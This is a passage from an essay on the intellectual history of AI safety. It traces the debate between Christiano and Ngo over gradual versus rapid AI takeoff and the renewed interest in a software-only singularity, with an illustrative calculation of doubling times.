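Researchers' beliefs did sometimes guide their choice of work. Ngo quotes Christiano's later defence of his research on human feedback, which was that improving AI early could make the takeoff more gradual. Christiano argued that without this research, people would underestimate what AI systems could do, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt once they noticed. He also preferred that training transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because cheap training would leave room for a sudden increase in spending.

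Ngo objects that people used this argument to justify speeding up almost anything. If better methods, more investment and greater public attention all come sooner, few limits remain to slow AI down later. He also points out that under Christiano's own theory, AI will increasingly help to improve AI, so early progress should compound. Whoever is right, the exchange shows that gradualist ideas led people to do machine-learning research, whereas the causal path from funding to experiments to gradualist beliefs runs the other way.

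### The return of rapid-takeoff views

By 2025 and 2026, many empirically minded safety researchers took seriously what they call a "software-only singularity", a rapid acceleration in which AI systems find better and better algorithms without needing more or better computer chips. This suggests that a machine-learning background doesn't reliably produce gradualists. If it did, the field should have become steadily more gradualist as more empirical researchers joined.

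Whether software progress speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI does all the research and that doubling the efficiency of its software also doubles the amount of research it does. The first doubling takes twelve months. If each doubling requires one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and the times add up as follows:

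12 + 9 + 6.75 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months

Under the formula, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years, so in practice some other limit would have to stop the process. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the one before, the second takes eighteen months, the third takes twenty-seven, and progress slows down. If each requires twice as much, every doubling takes a year, and progress neither speeds up nor slows down. Experiments that need scarce chips would make acceleration less likely.

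Ngo names Davidson, Ryan Greenblatt and Christiano as people who take this possibility seriously, though for Christiano he relies on talks and writing that are not public. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy when he wrote his takeoff report. Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood, one of the largest recipients of Open Philanthropy's money for experimental work. Ngo, who has moved to agent foundations and is now the closest of the four to MIRI's kind of theory, does not expect a software-only singularity.

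In September 2026 leading machine-learning scientists also warned of an intelligence explosion, so their experience with deep learning evidently did not stop them from worrying about one. But people can warn of an event without thinking it likely, and prominent scientists may hold different views from the typical researcher.

The newer view is also compatible with much of what Christiano argued in 2018, if the approach to human-level AI is separated from what follows it, as Garfinkel does. Researchers who have recently become more worried about speed may be thinking of what happens after human-level AI, and may not have returned to Yudkowsky's original position.

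Even so, the return of these views counts against a strong version of the funding explanation. Open Philanthropy continued to support experimental researchers after 2022, and the number of technical safety researchers at least doubled by 2025, mostly outside theory. But expectations of very rapid change became more prominent. The simplest explanation is that AI had become useful in AI research and people reconsidered what might happen next, regardless of their training or who had first paid for it.
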